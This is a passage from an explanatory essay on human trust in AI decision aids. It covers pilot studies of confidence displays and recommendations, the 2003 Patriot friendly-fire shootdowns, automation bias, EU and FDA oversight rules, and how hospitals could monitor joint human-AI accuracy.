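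The most direct test of how displayed AI confidence affects professionals is McGuirl and Sarter (2006), *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches with a neural network to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can call for nearly opposite responses, so bad advice can make a stall more likely. All the pilots knew how reliable the system was overall, and half also saw its confidence, which it updated continually.

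Pilots with the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response if it wasn't working, and they estimated the system's accuracy more precisely, even though the other group had been told how reliable it was overall. The experiment shows that information about the case at hand can improve experts' decisions, not just their trust ratings. It didn't test whether pilots' confidence in their own final decisions was calibrated.

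How much the system decides for the pilot also matters. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew similar approaches with no aid, with a *status display* that described the icing, or with a *command display* that gave instructions for responding. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but pilots given wrong information did worse than those with no aid, particularly with command displays. A pilot who receives a diagnosis still has to work out what to do, which gives her another chance to notice that the diagnosis is wrong.

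In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to choosing an airport when a flight can't reach its destination. They compared four versions of a tool, each used by eight professional pilots. The first was a plain table of information about nearby airports. The second recommended airports in an emergency. The third highlighted possible problems throughout the flight so that pilots could prepare early, and the fourth combined those hints with recommendations. In one scenario, the AI rated Hanover the best choice, but it had no information about traffic, and the airport was too busy.

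| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

Recommendations clearly led more pilots into the trap than the plain table did. The evidence that hints are safer than recommendations is much weaker, because the difference between six pilots and three or four could easily be chance. Hints can also mislead. Some pilots found it hard to ignore red highlights on slightly wet runways they considered safe. When an engine failed in another scenario, pilots with hints decided about as quickly as pilots with recommendations, and both groups were faster than pilots with the plain table.

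Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), which includes this experiment, also reports a more basic objection to calibrated trust. Pilots said they wouldn't trust an AI blindly, but they rejected the idea of judging during an emergency whether each recommendation was right. That would give them a second task when they were already busy. If so, pilots need to develop a suitable level of trust in the system before an emergency, through training and by using its support on ordinary flights.

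### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in that war, nine against real missiles and two against friendly aircraft.

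Several of the causes were unrelated to the crews' trust in the computer. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly. Weak communication links could also leave a battery "very much alone", with little information from other radars. Even a crew that doubted the computer would have had trouble checking it.

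Incoming missiles were also much rarer than friendly aircraft, which made alarms less reliable. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, while there were only nine real missiles to detect. If Patriot had one chance per mission to mistake an aircraft for a missile, an error rate of one in 20,000 would produce about two false alarms. Even if it detected all nine missiles, two of its 11 alarms would be false. A crew that felt 99.99% sure of an alarm because Patriot so rarely misidentified friendly aircraft would be badly overconfident.

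Hawley reports that operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but operators' training did not include this information. The organisation instead encouraged reacting "quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Training relied on routine drills, and inexperienced people often held key positions. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft.

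Hawley accepts that the operators relied too much on the automation, but warns against blaming them, since they largely did what the Army had trained them to do. That seems right, because the Army had in effect pursued the confidence goal by withholding the information that would have justified doubt.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. That would help only if they also had better information and the skill to use it. Even an accurate probability might not have settled whether to fire. Nine of the 11 alarms were for real missiles, so a crew should have been about 82% sure that an alarm was real. If letting a missile through could kill dozens of people, firing might still have been the better choice. The crews most needed a way to tell the two false alarms from the nine real ones.

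Experiments on security decisions have mostly used civilians. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from people or AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it, and those who knew a little relied on it too readily, but this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. The participants weren't soldiers, but the result suggests that a brief introduction to AI could leave new users trusting it too much.

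Armed forces now use AI for much more than air defence. In 2025, NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System, software that combines battlefield data to help commanders plan and choose targets. Armed forces rarely publish error rates for such systems, let alone figures on how sure commanders were when they were wrong. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified.

### What the rules require

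Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to understand their capabilities and limits, interpret their output and override it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on the system too much, which the article calls automation bias.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026 to listed uses such as emergency patient triage, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, the article doesn't yet apply to AI medical devices that read X-rays. The Act excludes purely military systems and leaves the detailed requirements for aircraft to aviation safety rules, which must take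 Article 14 into account.

Article 14 doesn't require evidence that users' confidence is calibrated or that joint decisions are accurate. A provider could warn doctors about automation bias without testing whether the warning changes anything. Awareness is a weak safeguard if, as in the eye-tracking study, radiologists barely look at the cancer the AI missed.

In the United States, the law exempts some clinical decision software from regulation as a medical device. The software must not analyse medical images and must let health professionals review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), revised in January 2026, explains these conditions and recommends describing the software's purpose, data and method in plain language. It doesn't require developers of exempt software to show that doctors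 actually review the reasons, or that they make better decisions.

An AI that reads X-rays doesn't qualify for the exemption, and the FDA sometimes does require evidence of its joint accuracy with human readers. For software that marks suspected abnormalities on medical images, the FDA's rule requires tests showing that the software improves readers' performance. For software that only moves urgent scans up the queue, its rule requires evidence of effective triage instead. Neither rule requires developers to show that readers' confidence matches their accuracy.

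Professional bodies are more doubtful about human oversight than these rules might suggest. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, notes that recent studies question whether people and AI reliably catch each other's mistakes, and calls for more research on the psychology involved.

### What monitoring would have to record

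Tests before approval can't show how trust develops over two years of use, or how an AI performs on one hospital's patients. To find out, a hospital would need to record users' decisions, their confidence and the true outcomes for a sample of real cases, much as in the test procedure described earlier. Where the work allows it, users would also record a first judgment before seeing the AI's advice. The hospital would also need to record the version of the AI, the answer and confidence it showed, and details that the user could have recognised at the time, such as the patient's age or the density of the breast tissue.

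*Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* recorded doctors' diagnoses before and after they saw the AI's output, so it could count both the diagnoses that the AI corrected and the correct ones that doctors abandoned. A hospital that stores only the final report can't distinguish these cases.

Recording all this for every patient would take too much time, but a sample is enough. A hospital system with 100,000 scans could collect confidence ratings on 2,000 of them, chosen at random. If it also followed up the outcomes, and the joint decisions were right about 80% of the time, its estimate of overall accuracy would be within about two percentage points of the true figure. It would need to search separately for rare but serious errors, for example by looking for patients who returned with a condition that the first reading had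 missed.

The version matters because an update can make users' experience out of date. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of one mammography program. The older version gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which appear between screenings, the figure stayed at about 45%. A radiologist who had learned from the older version how far to trust a low score would now be too suspicious of it for cancers visible at screening, but would have no reason to trust it more for interval cancers.
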